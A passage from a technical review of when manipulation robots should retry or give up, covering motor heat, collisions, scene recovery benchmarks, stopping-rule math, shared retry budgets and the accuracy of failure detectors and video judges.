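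Failed attempts that heat a robot's motors may also lead to more retries, because the robot may fail more often when its motors are hot. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) had an SO-101 arm try to lift a cube 20 times at each of three levels of heating. It succeeded every time with the motors below 45 °C, 75% of the time with the shoulder above 50 °C, and 70% of the time with both shoulder and wrist above 50 °C. Sagar and Senanayake raised success to 85% in both hot conditions by adjusting the policy's commands based on the motors' temperature, current and voltage. The adjustment can make a command larger, which would help a weakened arm lift a cube but could add heat if an obstacle blocks the arm.

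Longer-term wear is harder to trace to retries. Sagar and Senanayake report that the OpenVLA-OFT VLA's success on two-armed tasks dropped sharply within weeks, and that its developers blamed wear in a few joints. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. The mismatch between commanded and actual movement, on a normalised scale, was 32.9% for a new arm and 35.0% for one of the same model after a year of use. The comparison used only one arm of each age, so part of the difference may come from manufacturing. Telrandhe and Sharma had to re-seat their arm's wrist link after two of their five later sessions, but they do not say what had loosened it.

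A hard push can spoil later attempts by moving the robot's base, even if nothing breaks. In *Getting out of the way*, Bercik (2026) describes a coding agent running on Claude Fable 5.1 that pressed an SO-101's gripper into a table almost hard enough to pull the arm out of its clamps. The agent stopped in time and corrected its software. If the base had shifted, any movement calculated from its old position would have missed by the same distance on every later attempt.

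Protective software can prevent some of this damage, but it may have to recognise retries. Li's robot detects a stall when a joint's current is high and its position has not changed for 15 control cycles. The gripper then relaxes to a gentle hold. Other joints push once more at full torque, then drop to a lower torque until they receive a new target. A policy sends new targets constantly, so it could repeatedly restore full torque unless the software checks whether the new target lies behind the same obstacle.

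If a motor still reaches 59 °C, the software cuts power to every motor on the same cable. That protects the motors, but an arm without power may sag onto whatever is beneath it. An overload can also end the session. Hello Robot's *Handling Dynamixel servo overload errors*, a support page for its Stretch robot, warns that gripping hard for a long time or turning the wrist against a fixed object can overload a servo. The servo then stops responding until someone reboots it, and the joints have to find their reference positions again.

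### Collisions with other objects

A robot can also disturb objects unrelated to its task. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) measured this for three VLAs on 80 simulated two-armed tasks in offices, studies and kitchens. They counted an object collision if any object other than the target moved more than 1 cm or turned more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). They also counted any sustained contact of more than 10 N with the furniture.

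| VLA | Episodes with an object collision, clean scenes | Episodes with an object collision, cluttered scenes | Successful cluttered episodes with any collision | Failed cluttered episodes with any collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3% | 27% | 21% | 49% |
| X-VLA | 3% | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| π0 | 3% | 37% | 30% | 58% |

The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published success and collision rates. The clean scenes contained only furniture and objects that the task needed, which partly explains their low collision rate. In the cluttered scenes, Li and colleagues deliberately placed six to 15 obstacles where the arm would normally pass. Six obstacles roughly tripled the overall collision rate, and adding more changed it only slightly.

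Collisions were much more common in failed episodes than in successful ones. A collision can cause a failure, for example by knocking the target away, but a failing robot may also spend longer among the obstacles and hit more of them. Failing itself seems to add collisions, since π0.5's collision rate rose from 19% on single-step tasks to 32% on tasks with several steps, and the whole increase came from failed episodes. Li and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate until the robot is in situations unlike its training data, where it stops avoiding obstacles. Their measure records only whether an episode included a collision, so it does not show whether a robot that retried ten times hit more objects than one that tried once.

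### Can a policy repair a disturbed scene?

If a failed attempt moves something, the robot may have to repair the scene before it can try again. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,178 simulated scenes taken from actual failures of six policies on the LIBERO household tasks. The paper sorts the scenes into four levels by what the robot had to do next. The table shows the six policies' average success at each level, calculated from the paper's results for four groups of tasks.

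| Level | What the robot must do | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks | LIBERO-100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the action, since the scene has hardly changed | 24% | 38% | 47% | 23% |
| 2 | Adapt the action, for example to an object that has tipped over | 10% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 3 | Restore the object first, for example a displaced bowl | 11% | 24% | 6% | 13% |
| 4 | Clear away another object that blocks the task | 6% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

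These averages are rough. The paper lists identical scores for two of the policies in seven of the 16 combinations of level and task group, which may be an error. Even so, every policy did poorly at level 4, and none completed any LIBERO-100 task there.

Even level 1 was difficult, although these policies complete most LIBERO tasks from a normal start. GR00T, for example, averaged 86.5% on the standard tasks, but at level 1 it succeeded in only 7% of the spatial scenes and 52% of the goal scenes. A retry can therefore fail even when the scene has barely changed, since the arm may be in an awkward position or the policy may repeat its error.

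The benchmark also gives some evidence that continuing after a failure makes things worse. The policies' success rate was much lower when they started from states after a failure than from states just before it. It fell from 38.3% to 5.0% on the object tasks, from 35.5% to 4.0% on the goal tasks and from 26.2% to 0.3% on LIBERO-100. It was also lower after the failure than while the failure was still unfolding. The paper attributes this to policies repeating failed actions, which moves the scene further from their training data.

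In one example, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle. The policy kept reaching for the bottle without accounting for the bowl, and each contact moved the objects into a harder arrangement. Such cases show how retries can spoil a scene, but the researchers did not count the attempts or measure how far each one moved the objects. The drop in success therefore combines the effects of physical disturbance and the policy's difficulty in unfamiliar situations.

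Four people steered the robot through 3,184 recoveries. Adding these to the training data raised GR00T's average success in the failure scenes only slightly, from 17.8% to 21.2%. Ge and colleagues found a much larger gain, but they tested only four tasks, compared with 130 in LIBERO-Recover.

Telrandhe and Sharma also saw a large improvement on a narrow task. They added 25 demonstrations that began from failed states to the 51 used to train their *retrieve* policy. The policy then succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts, compared with 3 of 6 in the first session, although six attempts are too few for a firm comparison.

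### The effect of irreversible states

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, ruins the scene irreversibly with probability *q*, and otherwise changes nothing. Let *S* be the chance that the robot eventually succeeds if it keeps trying. Either the next attempt succeeds, or it changes nothing and the robot faces the same situation again, so

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*S*

and therefore

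*S* = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

If each attempt has probability *p* = 0.3 of succeeding and *q* = 0.05 of ruining the scene, the robot eventually succeeds 86% of the time. A robot with *p* = 0.05 and the same *q* eventually succeeds only 50% of the time, because each attempt is as likely to ruin the scene as to succeed. Both robots would eventually succeed every time only if failures never ruined the scene (*q* = 0).

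On an infeasible task, *p* is zero, so a robot that never stops will eventually ruin the scene. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of ruining it, the chance that the robot has done so exceeds 50% after 14 attempts.

Eventual success depends only on the ratio of *p* to *q*. Halving the risk of ruin helps as much as doubling the success rate, although the robot will need more attempts with the first change. In the 50% case, either change raises eventual success to 67%. Stopping early avoids some ruined scenes but gives up successes in the same proportion. After five attempts, the robot with *p* = 0.3 has succeeded in 76% of cases and ruined the scene in 13%, the same six-to-one ratio as without a limit.

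That trade-off changes when the chance of success falls with each failure, as the LIBERO-Recover results suggest it often does. Suppose *p* starts at 0.3 and halves after every failed attempt, while *q* stays at 0.05. The chance of eventual success is then about 47% instead of 86%, and the chance of success within three attempts is already 44%. From the fourth attempt on, each try is more likely to ruin the scene than to complete the task.

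The risk of ruin can also change from one attempt to the next. In the stuck-lid example, the first four attempts cannot destroy the lid and the fifth certainly will. A constant *q* suits sudden accidents, such as knocking a cube off the table, but modeling gradual damage requires a running total of the damage so far.

Few studies measure *q* directly, but the later SO-101 sessions give an upper limit. The arm succeeded in 58 of 79 attempts, and a person stepped in 11 times. Two of the interventions followed unnecessary calls for help. The other nine include setting up the cube at the start of a session, so at most nine attempts, or 11%, put the cube out of reach, which also took up a person's time. With both tasks treated as one, the formula gives an eventual success rate of at least 87% without help.

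Whether a state is irreversible depends on the robot's skills as well as the scene. Every scene in LIBERO-Recover is recoverable by design, and people steering the same simulated arm recorded thousands of recoveries. Most of the tested policies, however, almost always fail when a bowl is in front of the bottle. A policy that learned to move the bowl aside would lower its *q*, even if it got no better at grasping the bottle.

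## How many attempts should a robot be allowed?

A robot that keeps retrying an impossible task may eventually ruin the scene, but one that gives up after a single miss abandons tasks it could have completed. The best limit depends on how much each failure reveals about the task, how long the next attempt would take, and how much damage it could do.

### What a run of failures reveals

Let *π* be the chance, before the first attempt, that the task is impossible. Let *p* be the success rate of each attempt if the task is possible. An impossible task always produces *n* failures in a row. A possible one does so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided that attempts don't influence one another. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the task is impossible after *n* failures is

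*π* / (*π* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*)^*n*)

The next attempt succeeds only if the task is possible and the attempt goes well, so its chance of success is *p* times the chance that the task is possible. The table uses *π* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.6.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is impossible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 54% |
| 1 | 22% | 47% |
| 2 | 41% | 35% |
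| 3 | 63% | 22% |
| 4 | 81% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 5% |

The robot should stop when the time, wear and expected damage of another attempt outweigh its chance of success multiplied by the value of a success. Suppose an attempt takes 48 seconds and the operator values a success at 300 seconds of robot time. Ignoring wear and damage, the break-even chance of success is 48/300, or 16%, so the robot should try again after three failures and stop after four.

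Suppose each attempt also has a 5% chance of knocking the object out of reach, and fetching it is equivalent to losing 600 seconds. This adds the equivalent of 30 seconds to each attempt on average. The break-even chance rises to 26%, and the robot should stop after three failures.

The value of a success depends on what happens if the robot stops. If nobody else will do the task, a success is worth the full value of the task. If a person would finish it anyway, a success saves only that person's effort and the time spent waiting for them, so the robot should stop sooner when a person can help quickly and easily.

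*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula for software agents that can either search records for a missing detail or ask a person. In its example, the records contain the detail 60% of the time, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search. With a penalty of 8 it should ask after three failed searches, and with a penalty of 60, after six.

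The best limit rises slowly with the value of a success. In the robot example, doubling that value to 600 seconds raises the limit from four attempts to five. If each attempt at a possible task has a 60% chance of success, each failure cuts the odds that the task is possible to 40% of what they were, so another try soon stops being worthwhile even when a success is very valuable.

### Looking one attempt ahead

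This rule considers only the next attempt, which is enough if the chance of success never rises and the cost never falls from one attempt to the next. In that case, if the next attempt is not worth its cost, no later attempt is either, so a plan to make several more cannot pay off. The expected loss from planning five more attempts, for example, is the sum of the five individual expected losses, each weighted by the chance of getting that far.

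*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on deciding when to stop, proves a more general version. A problem is monotone if, once looking one step ahead favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later step, whatever happens. For a monotone problem with a deadline, looking only one step ahead is optimal. Without a deadline, the result needs an extra condition, but any time limit on the robot counts as a deadline.

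The rule can stop too early if a failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose a robot's first attempt has only a 5% chance of success, but a miss shows which way to move, so the second has a 60% chance. If each attempt takes 48 seconds and a success is worth 300 seconds, the first attempt alone is not worth making. Planning for both gives a 62% chance of success and takes 94 seconds on average, for an expected gain of 92 seconds. The same may be true of coding agents that learn from near misses.

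*Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) gives a formal example. A player watches a series of successes and failures and tries to stop on the last success, without knowing the success rate. A player who looks only one step ahead may stop when continuing is better. Each new success raises the estimated rate, so the outlook can improve as well as worsen.

In such problems, looking only one attempt ahead can lead a robot to stop too early, but never to continue too long. If one more attempt is worthwhile on its own, trying again is always right. If it isn't, the robot may still need to check whether a series of further attempts would be worthwhile before it stops.

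### When the estimates are wrong

The robot's designers rarely know *π* or *p* exactly. This table shows how many failures the robot should allow before stopping, again assuming that each attempt takes 48 seconds and a success is worth 300 seconds.

| Chance that the task is impossible | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 1 |

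Overestimating *p* can make the robot give up too soon, because each failure then looks like stronger evidence that the task is impossible. If a designer assumes 0.9 when the true rate is 0.6, with *π* at 10%, the robot stops after two failures instead of four and abandons 16% of possible tasks instead of about 3%. Underestimating *π* makes the robot keep trying for too long. If a designer assumes 1% when the truth is 10%, the robot makes up to seven attempts at *p* = 0.6 instead of four, which wastes an extra 144 seconds on every impossible task.

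Having a sensible limit matters much more than choosing the exact number. With *π* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.6, a limit of four gives an expected gain of 174 seconds per task, after subtracting the losses from the attempts. Limits of three, five and six give between 168 and 172 seconds. A single attempt gives 114 and a limit of 20 gives 102, while with no limit the expected loss is infinite.

If the designers know nothing about the success rate, they can treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first attempt. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 1/(*n* + 2), a result due to Pierre-Simon Laplace. This chance starts at 50% and falls to about 17% after four failures and 14% after five, so a robot with a break-even chance of 16% should stop after five failures.

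These figures assume that each retry has an independent chance of success. If the robot repeats the same motion in an unchanged scene, it may keep failing for the same reason. The coding agent in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* changed its approach on the second grasp to avoid this, but the same setting also shifted where it placed the object by 1.5 cm. Success was 76%, below the agent's expectation of about 85%. When the agent varied the grasp but kept the placement fixed, success rose to 83%. A retry should therefore change whatever probably caused the failure and keep the rest of the task the same.

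### A comparison on a real arm

Telrandhe and Sharma tested a fixed retry limit on the SO-101 arm from the pilot session. Without the limit, the scheduler called a person only when the cube was out of reach. The limit made it also call a person after two consecutive failures. The policies were the same under both rules.

Three sessions ran without the limit and two with it, for 51 minutes of robot time in all. The clock stopped while a person was helping, so each session had about ten minutes of robot time, with or without the limit.

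| Measure | No retry limit | Limit of two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Share of execution time spent on failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Human interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |
| Longest run of failures | 2 | 3 |

The limit saved no robot time, and interventions per success doubled. It had little to prevent, because no session without it had more than two failures in a row. *Place* attempts right after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 28 of 47 (60%) for all *place* attempts. Of the retries that did not follow a person's reset, 6 of 10 succeeded.

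A task with a 60% success rate fails twice in a row 16% of the time by chance, so a limit of two failures will often interrupt a robot that is working normally. *Retrieve* succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. At that rate, two failures in a row would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time and would be a much better reason to call someone. Designers could give each task its own limit, perhaps two failures for *retrieve* and four for *place*.

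### Where the human time went

The retry limit itself caused little of the extra human time. Of the 10.4 seconds of human time per success, 2.5 went to setting up the cube at the start of a session and 7.1 to dealing with cubes knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule. Only 0.8 seconds came from stops that the limit made necessary. The limit stopped the robot three times, but in one of those cases the robot would have needed a person anyway.

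One repair took 130 seconds, or about 6.2 seconds per success across the 21 successes. Without it, human time under the limit would have been about 4.2 seconds per success, so this single accident accounts for most of the gap between the rules.

The lower success rate under the limit is probably also mostly due to chance. The rule took effect only three times and did not change the policies, so it can hardly explain a drop of 13 percentage points. Neither this difference (*p* = 0.21) nor the difference in time lost to failures (*p* = 0.40) was statistically significant. Telrandhe and Sharma had planned 20 sessions per rule. They also excluded two attempts shorter than two seconds, a cut-off they chose after seeing those attempts. Including the two attempts raises the success rate under the limit to 68% and changes none of the conclusions.

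### Replaying a cost-aware rule

Telrandhe and Sharma then used the logs to check what a cost-aware scheduler would have done. After each failure, the scheduler used only earlier attempts to estimate the chance of success for an immediate retry and for an attempt from a fresh start. It called a person only if the improvement from a fresh start was worth more than the person's time.

A success was valued at 50 seconds of robot time, and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds. If a second of human time counts the same as a second of robot time, a reset has to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile. The estimated improvement was negative at all ten decision points, so the rule never triggered a request for help and would have avoided both unnecessary stops.

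The result held when the researchers varied the weight given to human time from 0.05 to 4 times that given to robot time. This is a weak test, because a reset with no estimated benefit isn't worthwhile however little weight human time gets. A replay also can't show what would have happened after a different choice. It does show that a few dozen attempts can be enough for the rule to favor retrying, sensibly, without a person setting a limit.

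### When a fixed limit would do better

The comparison largely left out the failures a retry limit is meant for. Telrandhe and Sharma had already retrained *retrieve*, the policy that got stuck in the pilot session. The camera also showed when the cube was out of reach, which ruled out most impossible tasks.

A fixed limit should work better than a cost-aware rule when failures persist, as they did for the policies that Ge and colleagues trained only on successes. It should also work better when each failure risks lasting damage, or when the robot is new to the task and has no record to estimate its chances from. In those cases, the first few failures are strong evidence against retrying, and a cost-aware rule may need many more attempts before its estimates become useful.

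The limit also protects against endless loops. On the SO-101, its unnecessary stops took about 17 seconds of a person's time over 20 minutes of robot time. An endless loop that began halfway through a ten-minute session would waste five minutes, and a robot left alone overnight could lose hours. Even a low chance of such a loop may justify a fixed limit as a backup to a cost-aware rule.

### Different responses to different failures

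The kind of failure also helps predict the conditions for the next attempt. After an empty grasp, the object is often still where it was. After a slip, it may have moved or fallen, and after a stall, something may be blocking the gripper.

The grasping program in *A Physical Agentic Loop* (Wang and colleagues, April 2026) retries once after an empty grasp but not after a slip, weak grasp, stall or timeout. If a camera check after a successful grasp suggests that the robot has picked up the wrong object, the program asks the user. In a small test with similar-looking objects, it succeeded in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 9 of 10 with retries switched off. A difference of one trial is too small to show how much the retry helps.

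The program can also retry by mistake. It misread 5 of 50 successful grasps as empty, and a retry would probably make the robot open its gripper and drop the object. Allowing only one retry limits this to once per trial.

Wang and colleagues describe the policy as deliberately conservative and suggest that a later version could grasp again after a slip. The present rule prevents recoveries like the one in *GraRe*, where a brush slipped and was then successfully grasped at a new angle. For a glass, though, one slip may be enough reason to stop. The best response depends on whether the object broke and where it ended up, so the robot should probably look again before it decides.

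### A budget shared across recovery methods

A robot with several ways to recover needs one retry limit that covers all of them. Otherwise it can use up its retries with one method and start again with the next. In *DiMuRe*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system with such a shared limit. They tested it on simulated LIBERO tasks that they disturbed partway through, for example by moving an object, tipping it over or making it slip from the gripper.

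A fixed program carries out each task. If the robot loses or misses the object, the system considers three recovery methods in order:

1. Replay the program's recorded grasp at the object's new position.
2. Plan a new grasp from the object's measured shape.
3. Let a VLA attempt the grasp for a limited number of steps.

The system may consider only three such candidates in the whole task, and each one counts even if a check then shows that the robot can't use it. If the first fault uses up all three, none are left for a later fault. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order can use up all three before the system reaches a suitable method.

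A second budget limits the number of control steps, which are the robot's basic units of movement. Each task has 1,000 steps. A grasp recovery may start only if at least 250 remain, may use at most 450, and must leave 150 for the rest of the task. A recovery that starts at step 600, for example, must end by step 850. Without those last 150 steps set aside, a robot could use all its remaining steps regaining an object and have no time left to put it down.

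On 801 disturbed tasks, the first two levels of recovery (reused program segments and ready-made skills) raised success from 58.7% to 77.7%. The average number of steps per task fell from 329 to 310. Recovery took extra steps, but presumably saved more by avoiding long runs that would have failed.

Recovery can also interfere with a program that would have succeeded without it. When Yi and colleagues moved the destination by only 6 cm, the original program completed 79 of 90 tasks and the version with recovery completed 67. The 801 cases do not include these results. The study did not compare different limits, so it does not show that three is the best one. Its robot was also simulated, so it did not wear out.

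Real robots have similar caps. *FAR* (2026), a study of learned retries, allowed an xArm robot three attempts per episode by default. *Recova* (2026) describes a two-armed system that limits each automatic recovery to 50 seconds and requests a new demonstration from a person after two consecutive interventions on a task.

### Attempts, time, force and damage

Each unit of measurement misses some kinds of failure.

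| What the limit counts | What it limits well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Repeated failures, including short ones | One very long attempt |
| Time or control steps | Stalls and slow failures | Quick failures that drop or move objects |
| Force added up over time | Long or repeated pressing | Drops and brief, sharp knocks |
| Estimated damage | Attempts that do more and more harm | Any harm that the estimate leaves out |

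Of the SO-101's 19 failed *place* attempts, 11 ended sooner than a typical success, which took about 24 seconds, and seven ran close to the 48-second cut-off. A limit on attempts counts all 19 equally, while a time limit counts short failures less than long ones, even though a short attempt that drops the cube can be worse than a long one that never touches it.

With coding agents, designers also have to define what counts as an attempt. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of tool calls, but an agent can submit a whole program as one call, and a loop in that program could produce many grasps. A call can also be used up without the robot moving. The planning system in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) allows 11 calls to its planning model per trial, and a plan that fails a check before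 the robot moves uses up a call just as a dropped object does. Of the 257 failures recorded, 179 were rejected plans. A limit on calls controls computing costs, but designers need a separate count of physical attempts to control wear and damage.

A time limit also affects whether a last attempt is worth making. *RESCUE* (2026), a paper on when a robot should act on a warning, measures the chance of success within the time that remains. An attempt that normally takes 24 seconds to succeed will probably fail if only 15 remain, even with a good policy. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), the instructions for an agent describe its 10,000-step limit as "a safety ceiling, not a target". Under these instructions, having steps left never justifies repeating a strategy that isn't working, and the agent must keep enough time to check the result.

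A limit on the total force applied over time would restrict gentle but endless pressing. An arm that presses at 10 N for 48 seconds accumulates 480 newton-seconds, or 1,440 after three such attempts. But a 100 N knock that lasts a hundredth of a second adds only 1 newton-second and could still break a glass, so the robot also needs an ordinary force limit. The cumulative total should exclude the force that the task normally needs, or the limit will stop a robot for holding an object.

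A damage budget allows fewer attempts when the robot pushes harder. In the earlier example of a stuck lid, an attempt at 40 N did 20 points of damage and one at 50 N did 40, out of a total of 100. A budget of 50 points allows two full attempts at 40 N but only one at 50 N. A limit of three attempts would allow 60 points of damage at 40 N and 120 at 50 N, which would destroy the lid. Damage to a real lid is hard to measure, so the robot has to estimate it from force readings and a guess about what the lid can withstand.

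For most robots, a practical combination would be a limit on attempts, a time limit for the whole task and a force limit at every moment. Designers can add a damage budget where they know enough about the object.

### How resetting a counter defeats a limit

A retry limit caps the total number of attempts only if the count isn't reset. Suppose a grasping skill allows three tries, the program that calls it allows three calls, and a scheduler runs the task up to three times. The robot can then make 27 grasps without any layer exceeding its limit. Vijayakumar and colleagues' system has nested retries, because repeated grasps and motions within a single action don't count towards its 11 model calls.

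A limit on consecutive failures can also miss a robot that fails often. *Recova* resets its count after a successful task or a new demonstration, which makes sense if success shows that the problem is gone. But a robot that alternates between success and failure will never reach a limit of two, so it could fail half its attempts indefinitely and drop an object with each failure.

False reports of success also reset the count. If a detector wrongly reports success after 30% of failures, a limit of three consecutive failures allows an average of 6.4 attempts at an impossible task, provided the scheduler keeps returning to it. Adding a limit on total attempts that reported successes don't reset would fix both problems.

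Yi and colleagues avoid the problem when their system passes a failed task to a planning model. They raise the step limit from 1,000 to 1,400 without resetting the counter, so the whole task can never take more than 1,400 steps. Resetting the counter would have allowed up to 2,400.

A counter should reset only when something has undone the harm or removed the cause it tracks. A count of motor heat can fall as the motor cools. A count of failed grasps can reasonably restart after a person has moved the object to a better position. Damage to an egg should stay in the count until someone replaces the egg, even if the robot restarts, another policy takes over or a coding agent begins a new conversation. The program that enforces the limit therefore needs to store the count outside the policy or agent that makes the attempts.

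## How can a robot tell that it is time to give up?

A limit on failed attempts works only if the robot can recognise a failure. That is easy when a cube lies beside the tray, but a plug resting on the rim of a socket can look almost the same as one that has gone in. Robots can use an alarm, which monitors an attempt and can cut it short, and a judge, which assesses whether a finished attempt worked. Both can miss a real failure or report a false one, so the robot will sometimes leave a failed step behind and sometimes repeat work it has already done.

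### Signals inside the policy

Before a VLA produces an action, it converts the image and instruction into long lists of numbers called internal features. *SAFE* (2025) shows that when a VLA is failing, these features tend to fall in the same region, even on different tasks. In one run, they entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

In the paper, a small network learns to convert the features into a failure score at each time step. Each training run has a single label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when a failed run went wrong. One version of the network carries a memory from step to step and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The other scores each step separately and adds up the results, so the total can grow high if a run looks slightly wrong for a long time, as it might during a stall.

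*SAFE* measures accuracy as the chance that its detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On tasks not in the detector's training data, its two versions averaged 77% and 78% over four combinations of VLA and simulated benchmark. The VLA's confidence in its own output was a much weaker signal, at 54% to 62% on the two VLAs that provide it.

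Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, attached similar detectors to three VLAs. They tested the one for π0.5 on 2,772 recorded LIBERO runs, of which 135 had failed. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

| Alarm threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% | 2.0% | about 67% |
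| 0.90 | 96% | 6.1% | about 45% |

The lower threshold catches about 22 more failures but adds about 108 false alarms, because successful runs are much more common. These results look better than *SAFE*'s, but the comparison is unfair because the detector had trained on runs from the same tasks.

The alarms also came early when the detectors ran live. On average, the first alarm came after 11% to 22% of the step limit, depending on the VLA and the group of tasks. That leaves plenty of time for a correction, but it also means that many alarms come before the robot has made several attempts. Such an alarm is a prediction of failure, which is weaker grounds for giving up than a series of observed failures.

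### Unstable plans and missing progress

Agia and colleagues combined two other signals in a system called Sentinel (2024). One is the consistency of successive predictions. If a policy predicts 100 actions, executes 50 and then predicts again, it has two predictions for the next 50 actions. These should roughly agree when the task is going well. Many policies choose actions partly at random, so the consistency score, called STAC, compares several samples of each prediction.

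A consistency check can reveal an erratic robot, but it may miss one that keeps repeating the same useless movement. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check the camera images for progress (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026, *FailBench*). This second check could catch an endless loop. *SAFE* points out that querying a large model slows down a robot that needs decisions in real time. However, a stall that lasts hundreds of steps leaves time for a slow check.

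The consistency score works better with some policies than others. In *SAFE*'s tests on unfamiliar LIBERO tasks, STAC scored 85% with π0-FAST, slightly better than either version of *SAFE*'s own detector. With π0 it scored 48%, no better than guessing. A simpler version of STAC that used one sample instead of ten scored 69% with π0.

### Gripper and motor readings

A robot can detect some failures from its own body's sensor readings, without a learned model. A gripper that closes completely is holding nothing, and a joint that draws a high current without moving is probably blocked. The gripper monitor in *A Physical Agentic Loop*, described earlier, detected 86% of empty grasps and raised false alarms on 10% of good ones. Li's stall detector waits 15 control cycles, which would take 0.3 seconds at 50 cycles a second.

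These readings can also help show why an attempt failed. In RoboARC, Wang and colleagues replayed failed runs and checked, in order, whether a joint had reached its torque limit, whether the object had left a closed gripper, and whether any joint had lagged its command by more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). If a step failed and none of these had happened, the robot had followed the agent's commands, and the commands were at fault. In the Standard condition, where agents relied on camera images, execution errors caused 55% of the failures that the researchers could classify, bad plans caused 36%, and wrong estimates of an object's position caused 10%.

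The difference affects what the robot should try next: after a slip, a firmer grip may be enough, but if every joint followed its command, the same commands will probably fail again. An agent's own account may not show which case applies. When Wang and colleagues also classified failures from the agents' transcripts, the classifications matched those from the replay for only 46% of 293 steps. In the most common mismatch, the transcript suggested poor execution although the joints had followed their commands.

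Body readings would have missed the SO-101's hovering gripper, which touched nothing.

### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

An engineer still has to decide how high a failure score must be to trigger an alarm. A method called conformal prediction sets this threshold using only successful runs.

In the simplest form of this method, the engineer records the highest failure score from each of 99 successful runs and ranks these scores. If the threshold is the 95th lowest, the next successful run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This is because the new run, if it is like the others, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only five of those places are above the threshold. With 19 runs, the threshold has to be the highest score, and with fewer than 19, no threshold can guarantee the 5% limit.

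*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during the run. At each moment, the threshold equals the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin. This suits a score that adds up over time, because such a score rises even when nothing is wrong. The engineer chooses a rate α, and the method guarantees that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α.

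The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector will catch failures. A detector that produced random scores could meet a 5% limit and would then catch only about 5% of failures. A 5% limit also does not mean that an alarm has a 95% chance of being right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and the detector catches 80% of the failures but also raises an alarm on 5% of the successful runs. It raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of its alarms are right.

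The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. *SAFE* sets its thresholds on familiar tasks and tests them on unfamiliar ones, where this assumption may not hold. Retries may also violate the assumption, because they often start from a changed scene. Engineers should therefore include successful retries among the calibration runs.

Navasardyan and colleagues note that detectors based on internal features become less accurate with clutter, changed lighting, new objects or reworded instructions. *SAFECAST* (2026) recovers part of the lost accuracy by adding altered examples to the detector's training data.

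### How reliable are judges of finished attempts?

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models as judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public datasets. Three-quarters of the failures had happened naturally. Each model received the instruction and a recording, usually a video, and had to classify the attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

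The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Judges did well when success depended on where an object ended up and badly when it depended on contact. No model scored above 0.60 on precise assembly, where a part may stop just short of its seat. A robot is also most likely to press against an obstacle in these tasks.

Training models specifically to detect robot failures did not help. The five models trained this way averaged between 0.50 and 0.63, and two of them classified almost every attempt as a failure, so a robot using either one would retry after nearly every success.

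When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to judge the attempt a success. Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 12 of 30 staged failures. More reasoning did not remove the bias, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best judges gained about two points at roughly three times the cost.

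The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so better judges may be available. It also used only images, although four of the datasets contain force, torque or sound recordings that might show whether a part had seated.

### What a 77% judge does to a retry limit

Suppose a judge recognises 77% of successes and 77% of failures. A robot may make up to four attempts, and each one succeeds with probability 0.6 if the task is possible. The robot stops when the judge reports success. Otherwise it undoes its work and tries again. The table assumes that the judge's errors are independent.

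| Outcome | Perfect judge | 77% judge | 60% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible task: robot completes it and stops | 97% | 80% | 66% |
| Possible task: robot stops after a failure it takes for success | 0% | 16% | 29% |
| Possible task: robot gives up | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Needless retries per 100 possible tasks | 0 | 23 | 41 |
| Impossible task: robot gives up | 100% | 35% | 13% |
| Impossible task: robot reports success | 0% | 65% | 87% |

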